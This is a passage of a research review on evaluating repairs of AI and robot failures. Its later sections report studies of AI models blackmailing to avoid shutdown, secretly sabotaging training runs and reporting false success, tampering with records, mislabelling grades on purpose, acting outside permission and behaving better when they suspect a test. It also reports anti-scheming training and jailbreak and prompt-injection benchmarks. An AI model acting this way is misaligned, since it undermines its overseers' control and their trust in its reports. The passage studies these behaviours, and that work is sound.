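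A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism with material from a different source or setting. The choices included:

| Failure | What the agents tried to improve | Held-out test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Behaviour in text adventures and other scenarios | Text adventures the agents hadn't used | Scenario |
| Making unsupported claims | Claims checked against source documents | Consistency of summaries with their sources | Domain |
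| Social bias | Reference letters and professional biographies | Scenes involving two people | Format and domain |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Attempts to hijack a prompt or extract secrets | The same weakness in an agent that uses tools | Format and domain |

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would be wins about one time in a thousand. But beating the untrained model is a weak test, since a method can do so without eliminating the failure. Chen and colleagues also used the held-out scores to help choose methods for later tests, so the scores weren't an independent test of the chosen methods.

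The held-out tests also may not share a mechanism with the others. Chen and colleagues use the same collection of text adventures as the held-out test for both power seeking and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They score different behaviour in each case, but a model that had only become more cautious might improve on both.

Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark, instead of the usual three, to use in trying to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one and barely improved on the other.

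In the main experiment, agents that worked on all three benchmarks found a method that improved every one of them, as the geometric mean required. One intervention can therefore reduce all three failures, so by the working rule they are related, and the benchmarks do not simply measure different mechanisms. The single-benchmark team's repair was too narrow.

The same thing happened in a larger experiment on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's best method on three benchmarks it hadn't seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, each team's average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero. For each team, performance improved on one unseen benchmark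 and got worse on the other two.

The jailbreak experiment also shows why a suite needs harmless cases that resemble the failures, since a model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing almost everything. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed it closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 6% of harmless requests, well below the 58% required to pass.

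Using several benchmarks didn't guarantee that higher scores would carry over to new cases either. Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor invent new conversations in which a model might show a particular failure, and a judge rated the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For hidden instructions, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and 2.1 with the top one. With only four methods tested for each failure, it's unclear whether the benefits had stopped growing or were growing too slowly to detect.

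## Novel-failure sets: failure mechanisms the system has not met

A repair system can do well on every same-mechanism suite and still fail when something breaks for a new reason. A novel-failure set tests for this, but it is hard to build because the evaluator must first work out which failure mechanisms the system has already been exposed to.

### New to what?

The same failure can be new to one system and familiar to another. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty an "agent-specific concept" and, for a trained model, measures it against the training data. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) also makes novelty depend on time, so a failure stops being new once the system has learned about it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) compares the present situation with everything the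 agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it, so under its definition a failure doesn't become new again when the system forgets it.

It is hard to find a failure mechanism that a language model has not met. Suppose a developer has tested an agent only on dropped connections, and the agent then encounters a full disk. The developer's tests did not cover full disks, but the model almost certainly read about them during *pretraining*, when it learned from a huge body of text. If the agent recovers, it may be applying a fix it read about. That could be all its users need, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle a mechanism nobody has described.

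Evaluators can rarely search a model's pretraining data, so they should say which kinds of exposure they have ruled out. Exposure in pretraining matters more when they are testing how well a language model writes patches, because anything the model has read about the failure can raise its score directly. It matters less when they compare an agent with and without a patch, since both versions have the same pretraining and the difference between them comes from the patch.

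*NovPhy* (2023) reports a practical definition of novelty from SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A situation is novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. A full disk would qualify if the agent assumed that saving a file always works. The definition in *RAPid-Learn* (2022) is too strict for novel-failure sets, because it counts something as novel only if the agent can neither know it from experience nor work it out by reasoning. A general repairer should work out unfamiliar failures, and this definition would exclude every failure it repaired that way.

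### Four ways to build the set

The most controlled method is to list the known mechanisms, keep one out of everything the repairer trains on, and test the repairer on that one. Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAPABLE* with a simulated robot arm whose joints can lock. They trained a small controller to correct the arm's movements when any of four joints had locked, then tested it with a different joint locked. They didn't use results from that joint to choose the tasks, the settings or the final version of the controller. Across 28 tasks, the arm succeeded 24.8% of the time without the controller and 59.3% with it.

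The weakness of this method is that whoever writes the list decides how different its entries are. Two locked joints arguably share a mechanism, since in both cases a joint doesn't move when commanded. The controller uses the same network for every joint so that what it learns from one can carry over to another. Khoshnazar and colleagues also tried five kinds of fault absent from training, including extra friction and a restricted range of movement, and found that the controller coped with some but not others. Results can also vary with what is left out. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repaired models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions, leaving out one type of disturbance at a time, and describe the transfer as uneven. An evaluator should therefore leave out each mechanism in turn rather than report only one.

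A second method is to split failures by date and test the repairer only on those that came to light after its training ended. This is easy to do and is the most practical defence against pretraining exposure. But a new failure can have an old mechanism, as the zero-days that reused known flaws show. The sibling-directory attack on plexus-utils entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in March 2026, but its mechanism was reported in 2013. The catalogue date can also be later than the fix. The fix for that attack dates from November 2025, so a model trained in January 2026 could have read it, though a split based on the catalogue would treat the flaw as unseen.

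Evaluators can also collect failures that other systems produce in normal operation. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took failed runs from several robot *policies*, the programs that choose a robot's movements. They found the point in each run after which the error persisted and started various policies from there. On the RoboTwin simulator, each of the four policies that had supplied the failures recovered from only 15% to 20% of its own. For each of these four sets of failures, the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70%.

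A policy's score therefore depends on whose failures are in the set. SmolVLA supplied 83 of the 200 test scenarios on RoboTwin. Judging by the results for each group, it recovered from about 33% of all 200 scenarios but about 44% of those from other policies. The leading policy, LingBot-VA, supplied none. Leaving out SmolVLA's failures would cut LingBot-VA's lead over it from about 26 points to 15. It would be fairer to use only failures from systems that are not being compared. Another drawback of natural failures is that common causes dominate and the causes are unlabelled.

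In the fourth method, outsiders design faults and inject them. The repairer's developers can't tune it for faults they don't know about, and the evaluator knows the cause of every failure. Auditors do something similar when they invent conversations to probe a retrained chatbot. But the results depend heavily on which faults the designers choose. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four language models with malfunctioning tools in 2,100 runs. The models recovered correctly in 18.9% to 67.6% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, they honestly reported failure 78.1% of the time, but when a tool only partly succeeded, two of them often made up a result. A designer who chose mostly access errors would therefore make the models look more honest. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did, although neither explained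 much (6.1% and 3.8%).

Injected faults may also be unlike any that occur in practice. *CARE* (2026) reduces this problem for robots by measuring how often policies make each kind of error at each stage of a task, then injecting errors in those proportions while varying the objects, lighting and layout. The resulting situations are new and realistic, but they don't necessarily involve new failure mechanisms.

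### Telling novelty from difficulty

Measuring how well a repair carries over to novel failures requires testing the unrepaired agent on the same failures. Suppose a repaired agent recovers from 70% of familiar failures and 40% of novel ones. If the unrepaired agent recovers from 50% of the familiar failures and 20% of the novel ones, the repair added 20 points in both cases, and the novel failures were harder. If the unrepaired agent already recovers from 40% of the novel failures, the repair added nothing there.

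Equal gains in points can still be hard to compare, because going from 20% to 40% doubles the success rate and going from 50% to 70% doesn't. It is better to match difficulty in advance by picking familiar failures that the unrepaired agent also recovers from 20% of the time. The evaluator should use one set of runs to choose the failures and another to measure the baseline. Otherwise, regression to the mean will distort the match.

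Evaluators can also compare the difficulty of test sets without using any system's score. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared the questions in new test sets with the old ones on three measures of difficulty, including the type of answer required. For repairs, an evaluator could compare the size of the correct fix or the number of steps a human needs to recover.

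Another check is to let the system learn from some of the novel cases. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new set of test images for a well-known image-recognition task. Existing models did worse on these than on the original images. If the new images had been unfamiliar in kind, training on half of them should have helped with the other half. But in two attempts, this training raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to only 85.06% and 85.36%. This suggests that unfamiliarity wasn't the main problem, although 1,010 extra images are few compared with a training set of 50,000. In repair, if a system improves sharply after learning from a few cases of the new mechanism, its earlier failures were probably due to novelty. If it doesn't improve, the mechanism may be difficult even for a system that has learned from examples of it.

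When the repair involves training, the unrepaired system isn't a sufficient control, because extra training alone might change its behaviour. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a test of robots that learn from human takeovers, therefore includes a control robot that gets the same number of training updates but no examples of recovery. For injected faults, *NovelGym* (2024) recommends measuring performance before the fault, immediately after it, and again once the agent has had time to adapt. The initial drop shows how much harm the fault does, and the later score shows how much of that harm the agent has undone.

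#### Checking that recovery is possible

A novel-failure set may include failures that no system could recover from. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines how agents behave when hardware faults corrupt their outputs. After a malformed request to a tool, agents recovered in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, for instance by noticing that nothing had changed and sending a corrected request. They never recovered from a "token storm", a burst of output with no valid action in it, because the benchmark ends the run at that point.

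Impossible cases can even make a test seem more reliable. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues examine tests that restart an agent from a failed state and record which next action works best. When every action fails, all of them tie at zero, so repeated tests agree and the result looks stable. They recommend reporting the share of cases in which every action scored zero.

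Li and colleagues had four reference policies attempt each scenario five times and kept only the scenarios in which 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This ensures that at least one of the policies can recover from every remaining scenario, but it also removes failures that defeat all four but that a better policy might handle. For the scenarios that people created by hand, the operators caused the error and then completed the task themselves, which can show that recovery is possible even when every reference policy fails.

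A system may be able to recover from a failure even if it scores zero without repair. In the robot-arm experiment, the unassisted arm scored zero on 16 tasks when the held-out joint locked, and Khoshnazar and colleagues kept those tasks in the test. If all 16 had been impossible, no controller could have averaged more than 43% across the 28 tasks. Their controller averaged 59.3%, so it must have succeeded on some of the 16.

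Impossible cases can still be useful, but the evaluator should score them separately. If a tool is permanently unavailable, the agent should notice this and tell the user. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests agents connected to tools through a common standard called MCP. It points out that current scoring rules can give an agent that reports the unavailable tool the same low mark as one that neglected to use the tool. It also reports that the same pattern of faults could ruin one task and have no effect on another, so evaluators have to measure difficulty for each combination of fault and task.

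### New tasks with unlabelled mechanisms

Many published "held-out" sets contain new tasks or new starting positions, but nobody has established whether their failure mechanisms are new. *FailPoint-X* takes its held-out failures from the same task configurations as its training failures, with different random seeds. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts robots from varied failed positions within the same families of failure they trained on, and explicitly describes this as a test of transfer between related recoveries.

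Even a large change of setting may leave the failure mechanism unchanged. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a model that helps robots correct their mistakes. The model improved success by an average of 17.4% on three tasks with objects it had never seen, and it raised the success rate for stacking a cube from 56% to 76% on a robot arm not used in its training. The paper attributes the gains with new objects to the similarity of failures across tasks. If that explanation is right, the results are good evidence about familiar mechanisms in new settings but little evidence about novel ones.

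A set of unseen tasks can mix new cases of old mechanisms, failures with new mechanisms, and tasks on which the system wouldn't have failed at all. A higher score after a repair could come from any of these, while a lower one could mean that the repair doesn't transfer or that it broke something that used to work. Labelling the causes of even a sample of failures would make the score much easier to interpret.

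### Agents that learn from their own failures

Two experiments from 2026 led to apparently opposite conclusions about whether lessons from a few failures help on other tasks. Both used unseen tasks whose failure mechanisms were unlabelled.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that keep the same language model but revise their own notes, instructions or harness after each attempt. The October study compared three frameworks. ReasoningBank stores lessons in a memory, SkillOpt edits a document of skills, and Evo-Harness changes the guidance in the agent's harness. The researchers used ten language models, though not in every combination, and four environments: household chores in a text game, customer service, online shopping, and navigation of working websites. The experiment went as follows:

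1. For each model, the researchers chose tasks that it had failed in three attempts out of three.
2. The agent began with no lessons and worked through these tasks. It could learn only from failures, and received no scores, explanations or correct answers.
3. After each update, the agent had one more try at the failed tasks that had prompted it (the source tasks).
4. At intervals, the researchers froze the lessons and tested the agent on a fixed set of other tasks.

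The agents recovered some of the source tasks but made little progress on the unseen ones, and some agents got worse. On the websites, they recovered 3.5% to 15.4% of source tasks, but most agents finished at or below their initial score on unseen tasks. In online shopping, GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100 on unseen tasks. Some agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 in the same environment. Extending the household chores to 800 tasks didn't close the gap.

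Some of these numbers are uncertain. On a forum website, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 55.6% to 48.1%, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 27 unseen ones. Some recoveries may also be luck, because the main experiment didn't retry the source tasks without the new lessons. A task that fails three times in a row can still pass by chance on a later try, so the lowest recovery rates may reflect no repair at all. The consistent pattern across frameworks and environments is better evidence than any single result.

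Many of the lessons were wrong. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while checking more shelves. It then recorded the exhaustive search as a successful strategy. In customer service, annotators found misdiagnosed causes in 53.2% of the updates they reviewed from Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank and 39.0% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness.

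Bad diagnosis was only part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues next kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct, in five combinations of model, framework and environment. This modestly raised recovery of the source tasks in all five, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was still no better than with no lessons. The researchers found that even correct lessons stayed tied to the particular steps and conditions of the original task.

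Lessons from successes transferred better than lessons from failures, even when the agents could see official feedback on their failures or explore further before writing a lesson. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a whole procedure that works, while a failure shows only that something went wrong. But the successes came from different tasks than the failures, and the agent had passed those tasks in all three attempts. Lessons from easier tasks may suit the unseen set better, since it includes many tasks that the agent can already do. Comparing successes and failures on the same tasks would separate the two explanations.

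*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) got much better results by training a separate 9-billion-parameter model to do the repairs. This "engineer" reads an agent's failures and writes code that intervenes at set points in a run, such as just before the agent acts. During training, Shao and colleagues installed each patch, had the agent repeat the same tasks, and rewarded the engineer according to the change in the agent's results.

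For the test on unseen tasks, the engineer saw ten failures from each of three benchmarks and wrote one patch per benchmark. The patches raised the agent's success rate on 1,270 other tasks by an average of 8.9 percentage points over three different selections of failures, with a gain each time. The gain is unlikely to be luck, since the unpatched agent averaged 44.3% in the main test and 44.2% across three reruns. Two much larger models without this training worked from the same failures and lowered the average success rate, Qwen3.5-397B by 4.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.4, though the second figure is well within the variation between runs.

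A narrow patch can help on many tasks. In online shopping, the agent often bought a suitable product before choosing the required colour or size. One of the engineer's patches blocked the purchase if an option was missing or the price was over budget, and told the agent what to correct. Full successes on the ten tasks in that batch rose from two to five.

The engineer had probably seen these failure mechanisms before, although the tasks were new to it. Shao and colleagues drew its training data from about 17,800 other tasks in the same three benchmarks. Its instructions also listed an over-budget purchase, an unselected option and a repeated action among the mistakes to guard against, and the shopping patch targets two of these. The 8.9-point gain therefore shows that a trained repairer can turn a few failures into a patch that works on many new tasks, but it isn't evidence that the repairer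 can handle novel mechanisms.

This also helps reconcile the two experiments. Both included household chores and online shopping, but the self-evolving agents had to discover which mistakes were worth correcting without successes or scores to guide them, while the engineer had learned from thousands of scored repairs in the same environments. The poor results of the larger, untrained models fit this explanation. A stronger test would be to train the engineer on two of the benchmarks and give it failures from the third, or to remove one kind of mistake from both its training and its instructions.

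### Robots that have to recover from real mistakes

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks for robot arms, and some policies now complete nearly all of them from a normal start. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how policies cope when a task has already gone wrong. They ran six policies on 130 tasks, recorded the failures that occurred naturally, and built 2,178 scenarios from them. A language model sorted the scenarios into four levels by what recovery required, and people reviewed its labels.

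The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, as a simple average over the four groups of tasks in the benchmark.

| Level | What the robot has to do | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T N1.5 | Average of six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the same action again | 48.4% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| 2 | Adapt the action, for instance by changing its grip | 26.4% | 25.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | Put a disturbed object right before continuing | 14.2% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
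| 4 | Clear or restore something else that blocks the task | 5.1% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

From a normal start, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on 97.1% of tasks and GR00T on 86.5%, so recovery is much harder for both. The averages don't show that every policy did better at level 3 than at level 2 on at least one group of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and another policy, π0, also have identical figures in 7 of the 16 combinations of level and task group, which is an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error. The overall trend therefore deserves more trust than the individual numbers.

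For the benchmark, these policies were trained on successful demonstrations, so the failed states were largely new relative to that training. But the levels describe how much work recovery takes, and the causes could be the same at every level. A bumped bowl may need only a different grip, or it may block the way to another object. The steep fall therefore shows that policies struggle with longer and more complicated recoveries, but not how much of the difficulty comes from novelty. Drawing some of the failures from the policies under test may also have lowered their scores, as it did in RoboRecover.

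The starting conditions were also partly artificial. Before each attempt, the evaluators shifted the objects by up to 2 centimetres. They began half of the attempts with the robot's gripper fully closed, so the robot might need an extra step before it could pick anything up.

Training on recoveries helped only a little. Liu and colleagues collected 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery in scenarios they excluded from the test, and mixed them into the ordinary training data. Average recovery rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. On the standard tasks, GR00T's success rate went from 86.5% to 87.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery training doesn't transfer to mistakes that arise during an ordinary run. But OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on the standard tasks, because it failed on fewer than 3% of them.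 The recovery training also froze part of the model that the original training had updated, and the study had no control that received equal training without the recovery data, so it's unclear how much of either result is due to the demonstrations.

RoboRecover supports the finding that normal performance is a poor guide to recovery. On its LIBERO scenarios, the policy UnifoLM succeeded 98.8% of the time from a normal start and 48.0% after an error. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded slightly less often from a normal start (94.2%) but more often after an error (64.4%). These recovery rates are much higher than those in LIBERO-Recover, but not necessarily because the policies were better. Li and colleagues had removed the RoboRecover scenarios that their reference policies almost never recovered from, and most of the remaining LIBERO scenarios came from artificial disturbances to the robot's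 movements rather than natural failures.

They also obtained larger gains from helping the robot. Returning π0.5 to its position 30 steps before the recovery point raised its success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. Handing control for 30 steps to a second controller, trained on other policies' successful recoveries, raised it to 71.2%. When a monitor decided when to step in, the success rate was 77.0% with rewinding and 75.5% with the second controller. Rewinding is easy in a simulator, but a real robot can't undo a spill by going back 30 steps. The trained controller doesn't have this limitation, but its training and test scenarios came from the same pool. Its gain is therefore evidence of recovery in new situations, but nobody has yet tested it on kinds of error missing from its training.

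## Alignment training tested beyond the evaluation that prompted it

Because retraining a language model can affect everything it does, an evaluator can test a single repair on failures it wasn't designed to fix. Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude models sometimes committed blackmail in a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the repair. Some greatly reduced misconduct in the test but did little elsewhere, while others also improved the model's behaviour in very different situations.

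### The blackmail test and its likely cause

In the test, a model works as an agent at a fictional company and reads the staff's emails. In one version, its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. Models from several companies resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

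Researchers call this kind of staged temptation a *honeypot*. Anthropic later added two more, in which a model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Across all three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

A lower blackmail rate doesn't show that the cause of the blackmail is gone. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to discourage something the model picked up in pretraining. They favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude's alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so it included few examples of how an agent should act. They think that when the model faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

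Two findings suggest that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its behaviour, though they don't rule out other causes. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct in the honeypots, even though the stories weren't written with the honeypots in mind.

### Training close to the test and far from it

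In their first attempt at a repair, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. This lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

The researchers then improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions, while it wrote them, to be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses avoided the same misconduct as the old ones but were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

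Finally, they tried very different training data, in which a user asks Claude for advice on an ethical dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to set a new limit on disruption, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests keeping people in charge of the riskier decisions. Claude has no tools in these conversations, and its own future isn't at stake.

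| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Approximate amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misconduct in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so choosing a distant subject was not enough on its own.

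The distance between the advice data and the honeypots does make a low score more informative. A model trained on near-copies of the honeypots may have learned only how to handle honeypots, whereas one trained on advice has to apply what it learned from conversations about other people's dilemmas to dilemmas of its own that involve using tools.

Even so, this is closer to a same-mechanism test than a novel-failure test. The process for writing the advice started from a summary of the worrying behaviour, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also used the honeypot scores to compare training sets, so the scores were not fully held out.

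Anthropic's automated alignment assessment is a broader check in which an AI auditor puts the model through many scenarios and another model grades its behaviour for problems such as deception and cooperation with misuse. On an older version of this assessment, the model trained on advice had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, below the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like data. Anthropic reports that training on the honeypot-like data did not improve performance on the assessment.

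### Why a narrow fix can be worse than it looks

Kutasov and colleagues call training close to the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Without such training, a fall in the blackmail rate would be some evidence that the model had improved more generally. Once the model has been trained on near-copies of the test, a narrow repair and a general one can both produce a score near zero, so the developer can no longer use that score to tell whether most of the problem remains.

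Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic trained only two released models on the honeypot-like scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded honeypot suite. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training scenarios.

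That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the later models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved well outside the honeypots, with a score for misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment less than half that of Sonnet 4. The comparison shows that a model can score almost perfectly on honeypots and still misbehave more than another model elsewhere, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of training data.

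Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak. They consider it sensible to train on that jailbreak directly, because the developer wants to stop that attack and can test for it. The developer should then claim to have fixed only that jailbreak, since the automated alignment researchers' repairs for one jailbreak benchmark didn't reliably work on others. Anthropic treated the blackmail differently because it believed the test had exposed a much wider problem.

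### A search for other failures

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other ways in which agents might misbehave. They invented workplaces, had an AI auditor play the people and tools in them, and adjusted the scenarios when they saw something interesting. They found four kinds of failure across models from six companies:

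- **Secret sabotage.** A research agent objects to a training run that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the run or its results in 11 of 20 attempts. In one, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported a successful run.
- **Help with fraud.** The founder of a failed company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.
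- **False grading.** A model has to label transcripts in which another model refused an order on ethical grounds. When told that the correct label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that the wrong label would have that effect, it did so 16.7% of the time.
- **Coaching a whistleblower.** Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a false safety claim. After the company blocked its own attempts to tell outsiders, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with safety researchers from other organisations.

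These rates don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and tuned them on some models more than others. A low rate may mean only that nobody found the version that would make that model fail. They ran each model 20 times on the sabotage and fraud scenarios, too few to rank the models. By the method they use for error bars, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16%. The grading test used 90 calls per model and condition, but only 18 different transcripts, all chosen because they contain refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

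The search shows that a model can score perfectly on the blackmail test and still fail seriously in other ways. It doesn't show that Anthropic's repair failed to generalise, because Lynch and colleagues didn't run the same scenarios on pre-repair Claude models, which might have done even worse.

The failures may also have a different mechanism. In the blackmail test, a model does something it may recognise as unethical in order to protect itself or its goal, whereas in the grading and whistleblowing cases, Claude breaks rules for the sake of something it treats as right. In the sabotage scenario, Claude models never intervened secretly, but several often blocked or altered the run openly without permission. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 attempts. A repair that teaches a model to reason about values could conceivably make this kind of disobedience more likely. Running the new scenarios on Sonnet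 4 with and without the advice training would help test this.

The false grading is also a problem for evaluators, because models grade many alignment tests, including Anthropic's automated assessment. A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in most cases, usually because it refused.

### OpenAI's anti-scheming training

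OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, ran a more deliberate experiment, training models against one kind of misconduct and testing them on many. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines *scheming* as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers measured the simpler category of *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

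Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception.
2. They gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models tasks that were impossible to complete without secretly breaking a rule. They also included nearly identical tasks with an honest solution, so that a model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.
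3. With the principles in view, the models produced reasoning and actions. The researchers kept the examples that reasoned from the principles and acted honestly.
4. They trained the models on these examples with the principles removed from the prompt, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the actions.

The training covered one narrow type of covert action. The 26 test evaluations included more than 180 environments and covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance, false reporting and other misconduct. Different researchers built the test environments separately, using different methods. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

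These figures count only clear cases of intentional deception, which people identified by reading the models' reasoning in every flagged run. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates. The tests were unlike the training tasks, but the two organisations shared the training and test data, so the tests were not strictly hidden from the developers.

The repair had a smaller effect on a set of conversations that OpenAI considers representative of real use. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of about 55%, compared with about 97% in the main tests. The percentages aren't directly comparable because OpenAI measured the two differently. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

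Another experiment came closer to testing whether the training removes a cause. The researchers first trained o4-mini to have a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it tended to act openly. In some runs, it announced its plan and later emailed people about what it had done. But the researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 in secret, so the training had weakened the planted goal without reliably removing it.

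### Better behaviour, or recognising a test?

A model can score well by always being honest or by being honest only when it thinks it is being tested. Either policy could carry over from the anti-scheming training to all 26 evaluations, but only the first would make the model more honest in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

After the anti-scheming training, o3 was at least twice as likely to write in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, though this happened in only about 5% of runs. To test whether this awareness affected its behavior, the researchers edited the reasoning and let the model continue. Removing the mention of a test from runs that had one raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%, and adding one to other runs lowered the rate from 24% to 18%.

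Awareness therefore affects behaviour, but stated awareness is too rare to explain most of the improvement. Even if all of the 5% of runs with stated awareness would otherwise have been deceptive, they would account for less than half of o3's fall from 13% to 0.4%. Unstated awareness could account for more of the fall.

Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case. It took no misaligned actions in one set of 100 honeypots, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of its responses to them. Anthropic then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with ideas such as fiction and testing, and suppressed these patterns one at a time.

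| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to the blackmail test | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing ten random patterns of the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so general disturbance to the model doesn't explain the increase. Awareness might explain most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 in the honeypots, but seems to explain little of it in the sabotage test. These are the worst results from suppressing many patterns, most of which had smaller effects or none. Suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning about the choice, so the figures don't directly show how it would behave if it believed the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing awareness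 raised Sonnet 4.5's rate in the original blackmail scenario from 0% to about 7%.

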